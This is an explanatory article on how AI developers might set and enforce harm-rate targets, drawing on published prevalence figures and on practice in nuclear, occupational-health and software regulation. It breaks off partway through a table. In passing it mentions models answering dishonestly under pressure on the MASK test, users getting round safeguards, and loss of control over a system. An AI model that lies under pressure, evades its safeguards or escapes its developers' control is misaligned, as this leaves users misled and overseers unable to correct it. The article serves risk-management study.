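# Harm-rate targets for AI systems: temporary excursions above the target and investigation triggered by a worsening trend

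## What a harm-rate target is

A harm-rate target is a limit an AI developer sets on how often its systems should cause or contribute to a given kind of harm, such as one serious case per million conversations. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. A harm-rate target fixes the severity and limits the probability.

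A developer with a target still needs a rule for brief rises above it, because the rate will vary from week to week and a brief rise might be a breach or ordinary variation. If the rate rises slowly for months, even if it never crosses the target, the developer must also decide whether to investigate or change the system immediately.

### Terms, with a worked example

The basic quantity is a fraction:

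harm rate = harmful events of a defined kind and severity ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of use during which the harm could have happened. A developer can count it in conversations, in users or, for AI agents that work on tasks by themselves, in hours of running time. The severity class matters just as much, because a developer that lumped mild and severe cases together would get a rate that mostly reflects the mild ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, grades the ways an assistant can distort a user's picture of reality, from mild (failing to correct a mistaken statistic) to severe (telling a user that he is right about a government plot).

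Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a week and its developer has set a target of one serious harm per million conversations. At that rate, 100 serious harms happen every week. Reviewers can't read every conversation, so they check a random sample of 2 million each week. At the target rate, they should expect to find two cases a week, each representing roughly 50 across all conversations.

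The *target* in this example is one per million, the harm rate that the developer aims to stay at or below. A *limit* is a level that the rate must never exceed, and the developer must act if it does. The developer could set the limit at the target or above it, for example at five per million. An *alert level* is a figure or pattern, usually below the limit, that requires someone to investigate but does not yet require anyone to change anything.

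An *excursion* is a temporary rise of the harm rate above the target. While the rate is still above the target, nobody knows whether the rise is temporary, so a rule that tolerates excursions in practice sets how long to wait for the rate to come back down.

Whether an excursion occurred can depend on the *averaging window*, the period over which the developer averages the rate before comparing it with the target. Suppose the reviewers find 2, 1, 4 and 1 cases in four successive weeks. With a weekly window, the only excursion is in the third week, when the rate is two per million, double the target. A four-week window gives 8 cases in 8 million conversations, which equals the target, so there is no excursion.

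If four successive weeks have 0, 1, 1 and 2 cases, no week is above the target, but the count is rising. A *trend trigger* is a rule that starts an investigation when the rate is rising, even if it is still below the target. With counts this small, the rise may be due to chance. A *false alarm* occurs when a trigger fires although the underlying rate has not risen. *Detection delay* is the time between a real rise and the trigger firing.

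*Investigation* means finding out whether a rise in the harm rate is real and what caused it, before anyone changes the system. *Remedial action* is a change that reduces the harm, such as returning to an earlier model version, restricting some uses, adding a safeguard or pausing the system.

A *tail event* is a harm so rare or so severe that the developer sees few or no cases in any reporting period. Counting these events never gives a usable measure of risk, because a weekly count of zero is compatible with a wide range of underlying risks.

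### True rates, observed rates and test scores

The true rate is the one at which harm really occurs in the traffic. The observed rate is the one that the developer's counting turns up. They differ partly through the luck of the sample, which a larger sample reduces, and partly through errors in the counting, which it does not. If the true rate is *r*, and reviewers catch a share *s* of the real cases but also wrongly flag a share *f* of the harmless conversations, then on average

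observed rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

The second term hardly matters for a common harm, but it can be much larger than the first when the harm is rare. If the true rate is one per million, and reviewers catch every real case but wrongly flag one in 100,000 harmless conversations, the observed rate is about eleven per million, and ten of those eleven are mistakes. If a better classifier then halves the mistakes, the observed rate falls to about six per million, even though the same number of people are harmed.

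OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that because the events it measures are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. It adds that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false positives. Human judgement also varies, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for that work agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Sharma and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels and report that over 95% of its grades fell within one severity level of the human grade. This gives less assurance about a count of severe cases, because a severe case that the grader marks as moderate still passes the check.

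A failure rate on a test set is a different quantity from either. Testers choose the prompts, usually hard ones, and count how often the model gets them wrong. OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to draw out bad replies, and cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. For example, with its October 2025 update to GPT-5, the share of replies that fell short on more than a thousand difficult mental-health conversations dropped from 73% to 8%, a cut of almost 90%. OpenAI put the cut in traffic from real users at 65%.

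Converting a test score into a harm rate requires knowing how often users make requests like those in the test and how often bad replies lead to harm. Suppose a model answers 5% of forbidden requests in a test. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a request, the model gives a forbidden answer in 0.5 conversations per million. If one in 1,000 does, a model with the same test score gives a forbidden answer in 50 per million.

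### What developers publish

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and about 0.01% of messages show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". The percentages differ sevenfold only because they use different units of exposure, users and messages. OpenAI separately estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It notes that the categories overlap.

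A later paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), gives 0.07%, or around 500,000 people, as the share of weekly users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. But 0.07% is OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania alone. Adding users who show signs of suicidal planning puts the share between 0.15% and 0.22%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. An error of that size would make a rate that meets its target look two or three times too high, or make a rate that is two or three times too high look as if it meets its target. The headcount is not OpenAI's either. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the percentage by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

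The 0.07% figure is an estimate of the share of users who may be in distress, not a harm rate. Some of those users would be in distress even if they had never opened ChatGPT, and the figure does not measure whether the replies made anything worse. OpenAI's post reports how much the share of inadequate replies in real traffic fell, but not the share itself, so an outsider cannot calculate a harm rate from it.

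Anthropic's figures come closer. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave the user with false beliefs, with moral judgements that are not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. The most common severe form, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. This too is potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, or acted on one, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user regretted an action delegated to the assistant appeared in 0.018%. The researchers think these are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following an assistant's advice seldom come back to tell it.

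All these rates are hundreds of times higher than one per million. In a sample the size of Anthropic's, a harm at the worked example's target rate would show up once or twice.

Sharma and colleagues also report that prevalence rose over time. The December data cover a single week and cannot show a trend, so this finding comes from a separate set of conversations, on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Both moderate and severe cases became more common in that set, most markedly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to those models, and they name other possible causes, including a change in which users send feedback. A change in the mix of topics could also raise the overall rate. In the December data, around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment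 potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If ten conversations in every hundred moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points even if the model stayed the same.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made numbers a condition of release. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions. It also required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model states when someone asks neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie. These are failure rates on test sets, and the second is a very lenient one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the thresholds near-meaningless. It also quotes xAI as seeing no serious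 concern in the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because few people would use that model as a general assistant. The post objects that the written criterion made no exception for intended use.

xAI (2025) repeated both thresholds word for word in December 2025, but its current public framework, in effect since 30 June 2026, contains neither (xAI, 2026). The framework refers to acceptance criteria with a margin of security but gives no figures for them. The company now calls itself SpaceXAI on its model cards and SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026).

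SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* places the model below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dual-use knowledge, which serves both research and weapons, but the published framework does not quantify those thresholds. The card also reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Neither rate is comparable with the old threshold of 1 in 2, because the grading no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The two rates can still be compared with each other, and they show a near-tripling from a low base, which a threshold of half of all answers would not have detected.

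### Capability thresholds and the missing rule

Most frontier safety frameworks, in which developers of the most advanced models set out how they will handle severe risks, use capability thresholds instead of harm rates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the research organisation METR, covers the 2025 policies of twelve developers and describes capability thresholds as points at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Developers can test for a capability before release, but they can count harm only after it happens. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for instance, describes an approach for identifying highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge.

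The severity of the events explains the choice. California's law on frontier AI, as xAI quotes it, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Such extreme events are rare, and a developer that waited until it could measure their rate would act far too late. Temporary excursions also fit capabilities badly, because a model that can help somebody build a weapon this week can still do so next week. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

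The June 2026 framework from xAI has no rule on how long a harm rate may stay above a threshold, or on a rate that is getting worse. It provides for automatic alerts when a deployed system breaches a threshold. For critical incidents and imminent threats, it calls for investigating causes and effects first, then acting "if necessary", up to a temporary shutdown. It also allows for new model evaluations when xAI has reason to believe the basis for accepting a risk has materially changed. A steadily rising harm rate might qualify, but the framework does not mention one.

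Gomez and colleagues argue that for continuous, low-level harms, the useful trigger is an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution. They write that no AI framework has yet adopted this principle. Because they tested criteria for reporting incidents, drawing on the EU's AI Act and California's law, this claim is better supported for incident reporting than for developers' internal procedures. Their own proposal, tolerance-based monitoring, comes from finance.

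A developer with a target of one serious harm per million would therefore find little written about AI on what to do after a week with four cases in the sample, or after a month in which the count creeps up. Most of the available reasoning comes from nuclear power, aviation, medical devices, occupational health and finance, and it supports four different views:

- The target is a limit, so any rise above it, however brief, is a breach that calls for remedial action.
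- The target is an average, so brief excursions are acceptable as long as the rate over the whole averaging window stays at or below it.
- A worsening trend should first bring an investigation, even below the target, and the developer should change the system only once it knows whether the rise is real and what caused it.
- Observed harm rates should not steer the decision, because the worst harms are too rare to show up in them in time, and the developer should go by what its systems can do and how well its safeguards hold.

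## The view that the target is a limit never to be exceeded

On the strictest reading of a harm-rate target, the target is also the limit. A developer that promises at most one serious harm per million conversations breaks its promise in any week when the rate is two per million, and it owes remedial action even if the rate falls back the week after. The writing on AI that comes closest to this view is about risk, which a developer estimates in advance, rather than weekly counts of harm. The view is weakest where it extends that reasoning from estimated risk to a brief rise in observed harm.

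### Risk tolerance and paired indicators

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk that developers "commit to not overshoot", so that risk stays below unacceptable levels "at all times". They prefer to express the tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a limit on the probability of a specific scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally a regulator would set the tolerance, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

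A developer can't observe a yearly probability directly, so the framework uses two measurable stand-ins. A *key risk indicator* shows how dangerous a system could be, and is most often its score on a capability test. A *key control indicator* shows how well the protections work, and could be the number of interactions per month in which users get round a model's safeguards. The developer sets the thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another.

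Campos and colleagues give one such pair, which they label fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must keep it at security level 3, on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. The purpose is to keep the annual risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%.

As an invented example, suppose experts judge that criminals who stole a model with that score would have a 20% chance of causing the damage. To keep the overall risk at 1%, the yearly chance of theft can be at most 5%, which level 3 security achieves. If a stronger model raises the 20% to 50%, the chance of theft must fall to 2%. Any two of tolerance, capability and protection determine the third. Because few protections exist against the gravest risks, Campos and colleagues expect that developers will mostly have to adjust capability.

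If a developer can't meet the control threshold, development goes on hold until it can. The framework has no grace period, so it is as strict on this point as the view requires. It also covers real harm after release, when a developer could track incidents through its usage logs and add protections if they crossed a set threshold. However, it does not specify the period over which to average incidents, or what to do if the number drops back by itself.

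Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a control threshold keeps risk below the risk tolerance. A developer could therefore meet every threshold and still exceed its risk tolerance without anyone knowing.

### Margins of safety

One response to that uncertainty is to stop well short of the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers and governments should prevent the gravest harms from ever occurring instead of adding safeguards afterwards. The paper calls intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them.

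They therefore set their thresholds early. They suggest that a model's ability to copy itself could be a red line, but they put the threshold several levels before that point. For help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they recommend staying well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Anyone can download published weights, and the developer can't recall them. They also recommend setting some thresholds without regard to safeguards, because in early 2025 users could get around nearly all of them.

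Raman and colleagues also object to judging a new model only by comparison with models already on the market. Each release might add only a little risk, but the baseline would rise every time, and the total risk could grow without end. A harm-rate target would have the same problem if its developer reset it each quarter to the previous quarter's rate instead of keeping it fixed.

In practice their position is milder than the word "absolute" suggests. On this reading, a breach always requires a response, but not necessarily a shutdown. Some of their thresholds call for stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. They also think a small, detectable increase in capability should prompt a closer look without counting as intolerable, partly because a stricter rule would penalise developers for measuring carefully.

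### The argument from irreversible harm

The main reason to reject any averaging is that some harms cannot be undone. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule that averages the harm rate over a month allows a good week to cancel out a bad one.
2. This is reasonable when the developer can repair or compensate the harm, as when an assistant gives wrong advice about a refund, because the monthly total is then what matters.
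3. Nobody can repair some harms. A quiet month afterwards means fewer new victims, but it does nothing for people who have already died.
4. A catastrophe can be so large that no later improvement could match it, or it can destroy the conditions in which anything would improve.
5. For harms of this kind, a developer must act while the risk is high, before it knows whether the rise would have passed by itself.

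In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan write that advanced AI could cause "poorly predictable, irreversible, large-scale harm". The argument for a strict limit depends on harm being of this kind, but they do not discuss excursions.

Step 3 is not enough without step 4. Every death is irreversible, but road-safety officials can still sensibly compare yearly totals, because a lower rate next year saves lives. Such comparisons stop making sense when a single incident is large enough. For an assistant with 100 million conversations a week, a target of one death per million conversations would allow 100 deaths a week. After an incident that killed 10,000 people, the developer would need almost two years without a single death to bring its average back to the target, and it would be perverse to say at the end that it had complied.

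The argument also has a gap, because low probabilities of harm in some periods can offset a high one in another before any harm occurs. Take a tolerance of a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. A developer could run a 0.89% risk in January and a 0.01% risk in each of the other eleven months, for a total of 1%. January's risk, if it continued, would amount to more than 10% a year, but the yearly tolerance by itself permits it. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a risk "budget" for developers to divide among capabilities, such as coding, but do not discuss dividing it unevenly over time. Their phrase "at all times" suggests that they would still count January as a breach.

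The case for acting in January needs other reasons. The developer can't guarantee that the other eleven months will be quiet, so it is relying on later safety that it may never deliver. A day of delay also adds far more risk in January than in June, since the daily risk is 89 times as high. And if the catastrophe happens in January, low risk in later months can't make up for it. These reasons justify a cap on risk at each moment as well as over the year, at least for harms that satisfy step 4.

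Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate reason to escalate an incident. They assess it in four layers, asking whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. Stolen model weights, for example, may be impossible to contain because thieves can make any number of copies.

### Ceiling values in workplace air

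Occupational health has had a never-exceed rule for decades. In the United States, *Air contaminants* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits workers' exposure to listed substances. Some limits are marked C, for ceiling, and exposure to those substances "shall at no time exceed" the figure given. Other limits apply to the average over eight hours. A ceiling makes sense for a gas that injures quickly, because breathing clean air afterward doesn't undo the injury.

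Even this rule allows averaging when an employer can't monitor exposure from instant to instant. The employer must then use a 15-minute average, which may not exceed the ceiling at any time in the working day. The eCFR's *Gases, vapors, fumes, dusts, and mists*, the corresponding rule for construction work, has the same fallback and specifies air samples from the worker's breathing zone.

An employer can therefore comply with an "at no time" rule despite a short excursion above the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10 units, five minutes at 21 and ten minutes at 3 give a 15-minute average of 9, so the employer has complied even though the worker breathed more than double the ceiling for five minutes. But the rule allows the 15-minute window only because of the limits of measuring instruments, and it does not permit the employer to exceed the ceiling.

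A developer that copied the rule would use the shortest window in which it could measure its harm rate, which is long for rare harms. The sample in the worked example is 2 million conversations a week, or about 12,000 an hour. At a true rate of one per million, nearly every hour's sample would contain no cases, and an hour with a single case would show a rate of about 84 per million. An hourly ceiling would be meaningless, and even a weekly one would be based on two expected cases.

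A ceiling is in one respect easier to defend for AI than for workplace air. The same worker breathes bad air in the morning and clean air in the afternoon, and for some substances the body may recover. But the users an assistant harms in a bad week are mostly different people from those who go unharmed in a good week, so they don't benefit when the good week lowers the average.

### Diseases notified from the first case

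The International Health Regulations, which bind countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), contain a rule that needs no rate at all. According to WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*, a country must report a single case of any of four diseases immediately, "irrespective of the context in which it occurs":

- smallpox
- poliomyelitis due to wild-type poliovirus
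- human influenza caused by a new subtype
- severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)

The text as amended in 2024, which appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), keeps all four on the grounds that even one case is unusual or unexpected and may have a serious impact on public health. National authorities must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and they then have 24 hours to notify WHO.

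Countries must report the first case to WHO for only a few diseases. For others that can also spread rapidly across borders, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, a country first judges whether the event's public health impact is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether the disease could spread internationally, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. It notifies WHO only if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. Until 2007, countries had to report every case of cholera, plague and yellow fever automatically.

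The duty is also a duty to notify. The regulations separately require countries to build the capacity to start preliminary control measures immediately, but a case of smallpox does not automatically trigger any particular remedy. The precedent therefore supports raising the alarm at the first case more directly than it supports changing the system at that point.

Gomez and colleagues carry the idea over to AI. Three kinds of incident in their framework trigger immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm: a model assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Escalation here means international coordination, so this too is an alarm and not yet a remedy. They give three conditions that together justify moving so early:

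- The time in which anyone could intervene is short.
- Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- No single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

The last condition matters especially for AI developers. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, but the attack would happen elsewhere, perhaps months later. Under California's law on frontier AI, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage, by which time it is too late to prevent that harm.

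### Crossing the limit by chance

A developer who applies the strict view to an ordinary count can end up responding to chance variation. In the worked example, reviewers expect two cases a week when the true rate is exactly on target, but by luck alone they will find three or more in about one week in three. A developer who treated each of those weeks as a breach would need about 17 remedies a year for a system that had never become worse. The count would usually fall the following week anyway, so a useless remedy would seem to have worked.

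A defender of the view can reply that the limit should apply to the estimated risk, with a margin, rather than to the raw count. Nuclear power regulators already work this way. Behrens and Özcan report that US operators must demonstrate a risk of reactor failure below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one failure a century on average. A regulator would learn almost nothing by counting failures, so operators have to show by analysis that they are below the limit.

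Raman and colleagues offer a way to build in the margin when a harm rate is estimated from a sample. They discuss uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help. A developer can check whether the average result is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) is below it. Using the upper end puts the burden of proof on the developer.

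That burden is hard to meet when cases are few. A week with no cases in 2 million conversations does not show that the rate is below one per million, because a true rate of 1.5 per million would still produce such a week about 5% of the time. With four weeks of data, or 8 million conversations, the developer could show with 95% confidence that it was under the limit only if reviewers found three or fewer cases, whereas a rate equal to the target would produce eight on average. To pass in six months out of seven, its true rate would have to be about a quarter of the target.

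Failing such a test does not prove that the rate is too high. The sample may just be too small, and Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to more work with a larger sample. So even the strict view ends up requiring investigation. A developer can avoid the delay by restricting the system while it gathers more data, but it will sometimes restrict a system that was within the limit all along.

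The other reply is to drop the rate and apply the limit to single events of the most serious kind, as the health regulations do for smallpox. Chance is a much weaker explanation for such an event. If a developer would tolerate one in ten years, and the risk is exactly at that level, the probability of seeing one in any given week is about 0.2%. The first event is therefore already strong evidence that the true risk is higher.

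But the case must be real, and for events this rare most automated flags are mistakes. The health regulations address this by tying the duty to WHO's case definitions and allowing time for assessment. An AI developer would need an equally precise definition of harms such as serious help with a biological weapon, and experts who could check a flagged conversation within hours. Gomez and colleagues also require a finding that AI was a causal factor before an incident can count as an immediate trigger.

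### The harms that suit a strict limit

The view holds best for harms that are catastrophic and irreversible in a single event, and that the developer can recognise when they begin. Examples include help with a mass-casualty weapon, theft of model weights and loss of control over a system. The acceptable number of such events is so close to zero that an excursion above it can hardly be normal variation, and waiting for a second event could be disastrous.

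The case for a strict limit is weaker for harms that are grave for one person but occur regularly across a very large number of users, such as an assistant encouraging someone to harm himself. Later improvement doesn't help that user, so the developer has reason to act on each case. But if it treated every case as a breach of its overall limit, it would be in breach every week. It could workably set a limit on the estimated rate, with a margin, if it can review enough conversations to support the estimate.

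The view is least suited to harm that is mild, common and continuous. Gomez and colleagues point out that some psychological harms from chatbots have no clear beginning or end, so a trigger that fires whenever such harm is present would fire permanently, and escalation would become meaningless.

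## The view that the target is an average that allows brief excursions

A developer can also treat its target as an average over a long window, such as a year. A brief excursion above the target is then not a breach as long as lower rates in the rest of the window make up for it.

Some rules for nuclear reactors, workplace air and online services set a limit on an average and allow brief excursions above it. All three fields add rules about single episodes, because an average alone permits some very bad weeks.

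### The case for averaging

The number of people harmed in a year is the average harm rate per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations. An assistant with 100 million conversations a week has 5.2 billion a year, so an average of one serious harm per million means 5,200 serious harms, whether the rate was steady or varied from week to week. If every harm counts equally and the developer wants as few people harmed as possible, the average is the right thing to measure. A limit on each week's rate can favor the system that harms more people. With a weekly limit of one per million, a system that stayed at 0.99 all year would pass after harming 5,148 people, while one that stayed at 0.5 except for a single week at 2 would fail after harming 2,750.

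Radiation protection uses similar reasoning. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled its dose standards, in 1991, it assumed that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. If so, a worker's risk depends on the total dose, however it is spread over time. The NRC also assumed that some other injuries occur only above a certain dose, so keeping every dose below that level prevents them. Averaging therefore suits harm that grows in proportion to exposure, but a cap is better for harm that begins or worsens sharply at some point.

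*Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule, would let workers exceed certain yearly dose limits if their employers took certain actions and kept the doses below multiyear limits. In the same proposal, the NRC questions the no-threshold assumption, which is hard to reconcile with this change. If small doses do less harm than the assumption implies, it matters more whether a worker receives a dose all at once.

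A long window also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 0.8 per million, comfortably within the target, and reviewers check 2 million conversations a week. By chance, they will find a rate above the target in more than one week in five. If they measured the rate over a full year instead, it would exceed the target in roughly one year in a hundred.

Finally, some improvements raise the harm rate before they lower it. A developer that replaces an old safeguard may have a higher rate for a few days while it finds the new one's faults. If every rise above the target counted as a breach, the developer would have a reason to delay the replacement, even if the new safeguard would prevent far more harm over the year than the switch caused.

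### How nuclear regulators average risk

Reactor operators face the same problem whenever they take a pump or a generator out of service to repair it. The NRC's answer starts from its safety goals of 1986, which set the acceptable risk from reactors at 0.1% of the other risks that the public faces. Since nobody can measure that directly, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, uses two frequencies that engineers calculate from a model of the plant:

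- Core damage frequency is how often, on average, accidents would damage the reactor core. It stands in for the risk of death from cancer, and the guide's reference value is one in 10,000 per reactor-year.
- Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could get away. It stands in for the risk of early death, and its reference value is one in 100,000.

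Behrens and Özcan describe the first value as something operators must demonstrate, but in the guide itself the NRC calls the numbers "indicative values only". It uses them to judge changes that an operator proposes to a plant or its operating rules. If a change would increase core damage frequency by less than one in a million per year, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total frequency. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year, the operator must show that the total is below one in 10,000 per year. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

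Core damage frequency is an average over the plant's normal operation, including the time when some equipment is out of service. The risk at a particular moment can be much higher than the average. For example, a power cut is more dangerous while a backup generator is under repair.

A plant's operating rules therefore set a *completion time*, typically between 8 hours and 14 days, within which the operator must restore the equipment or take some other step, such as shutting down. An operator that wants a longer completion time has to calculate how much risk a single outage would add. Regulatory Guide 1.177, in the edition that the NRC published in 2011, gives the formula:

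added risk = (core damage frequency with the equipment out − baseline core damage frequency) × duration

The guide treats the added risk as small if it is below one in a million for core damage and below one in 10 million for a large early release.

In an invented example, a plant's baseline risk of 2 in 100,000 per year rises to 12 in 100,000 while a generator is out, an increase of one in 10,000 per year. A three-day outage lasts 3/365 of a year, so it adds about 0.8 in a million, which is within the cap. A seven-day outage adds about 1.9 in a million, which exceeds it. During the three-day outage, the plant's risk is above the reference value of one in 10,000, but the guide allows this because the period is short. If the extra risk were twice as high, the outage could last only half as long.

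The cap applies to each outage separately, and the NRC notes that operating rules do not usually restrict how often an operator may take equipment out of service. An operator who wants a permanent change must therefore also pass the test on the yearly average. In the example, 13 additional three-day outages a year would each be within the cap, but together they would add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly average, an increase the NRC would not normally consider.

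For a one-time extension, the 2011 guide allows ten times as much added risk if the operator takes effective measures to reduce it. These could include testing the remaining backup equipment beforehand or avoiding other maintenance at the same time. The operator must also identify combinations of equipment that would be especially dangerous to have out together, and keep checking the plant's overall condition as it changes.

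The NRC accepts some added risk partly because shutting down a reactor can itself lead to an accident. An operator may therefore compare that risk with the risk of continuing to run. The guide cautions that if both risks are unacceptably large, the operator should look for ways to reduce them rather than use one to excuse the other. A similar comparison applies when an AI developer considers going back to an earlier model version, because the earlier version may have faults that the newer one fixed.

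The 2018 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174 is the latest, according to the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides last updated in February 2026. The NRC replaced the 2011 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.177 in January 2021, according to its notice, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). The caps above therefore illustrate the method, and an operator would need to take the values in force from the 2021 edition. Any of these figures may change soon, because an executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale.

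The nuclear method does not apply directly to AI. The NRC averages risk calculated before any accident has happened, whereas a developer that averages its harm rate is counting people who have already been hurt. The NRC also never treats a month without accidents as offsetting a meltdown.

The calculation is also more reliable for a reactor than for an AI system. The NRC explains that errors in the plant model tend to affect the figures with and without the equipment in much the same way, so the difference between them is fairly dependable. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), AI is harder because engineers can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with power equipment, and because AI systems can fail in ways that nobody included in the risk model. A developer that switched off one safeguard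 for three days would be much less sure how much risk it had added. It could count common harms afterwards, but for catastrophic ones it would have only the estimate.

### Short-term limits on workplace exposure

Many limits on chemicals in workplace air apply to a *time-weighted average*, usually over an eight-hour shift. The employer multiplies each concentration by the number of hours the worker breathed it, adds the results and divides by eight. A worker who breathes 4 parts per million of a substance for one hour and 0.5 for the other seven has an average exposure of (4 × 1 + 0.5 × 7) ÷ 8, or about 0.94 parts per million.

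Some substances also have a *short-term exposure limit*, which caps the average exposure over any 15 minutes. The US limits for benzene, which can cause leukaemia, are 1 part per million over eight hours and 5 parts per million over any 15 minutes. If a worker breathes 8 parts per million for 15 minutes and 0.5 for the rest of the shift, the eight-hour average is only about 0.73, but the employer has broken the short-term limit. A short-term limit is still an average, unlike a ceiling value, which the level should not exceed even for a moment.

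The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional body whose recommended limits many employers follow, also restricts how often exposure may rise. Exposures between the eight-hour limit and the short-term limit should last less than 15 minutes, occur no more than four times a day and be at least an hour apart. The short-term limit caps how high exposure may rise, and the eight-hour limit, which applies to the average, caps the total.

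An AI developer could copy this arrangement with a yearly average and a higher weekly limit, but it would need a different reason for choosing the weekly figure. Toxicologists can study what a short, intense exposure does to a body. For most AI harms, there is no comparable evidence that ten cases in one week are worse than ten cases over ten weeks. There may be exceptions. For example, a crisis line might be able to help a few distressed users sent by an assistant each day, but not hundreds at once.

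### Error budgets in software

Software engineers who run online services use a form of averaging called an *error budget*. A team sets an objective, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days, and the other 0.1% is the budget. If the service receives 10 million requests in that time, 10,000 may fail. A complete outage could last about 43 minutes before it used up the budget. The team can use the budget for accidents or for deliberate risks, such as releasing new features quickly.

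When a service uses up its budget, the team typically stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service meets its objective again. In an example policy published by Google, whose engineers popularised the method, the team halts all changes except urgent fixes and security patches once a service has exceeded its budget for the previous four weeks. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must write up what went wrong, even if most of the budget is left.

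Teams also track how fast they use up the budget. A service that fails at ten times the permitted rate will use up a 30-day budget in three days, and an alert based on that speed can go off within hours. A team can therefore judge its reliability over a month and still detect problems early.

A developer that overspent a harm budget would have to take remedial action instead of freezing new releases. A freeze makes sense when releases are the main cause of failures, but if the version already in use is harming people, a freeze leaves it in place.

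A budget also encourages people to use up what is left. This is harmless when the result is a failed request that the user can repeat, but a developer with 2,000 harms left in its budget in December would be wrong to treat them as room for a risky launch. The NRC rejects that attitude in nuclear regulation. It writes that it could in theory have let operators use up all the room between their current risk and the minimum acceptable level of protection, but it chose to permit only small increases so that reactors would normally operate with a margin, because safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

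### A two-week spike

Suppose the assistant's developer averages its harm rate over a year, and a faulty update pushes the rate up to ten per million for two weeks before the developer fixes it. Whether the developer meets its target depends on the rate during the rest of the year:

| | Normal rate of 0.5 per million | Normal rate of 0.8 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in 50 normal weeks | 2,500 | 4,000 |
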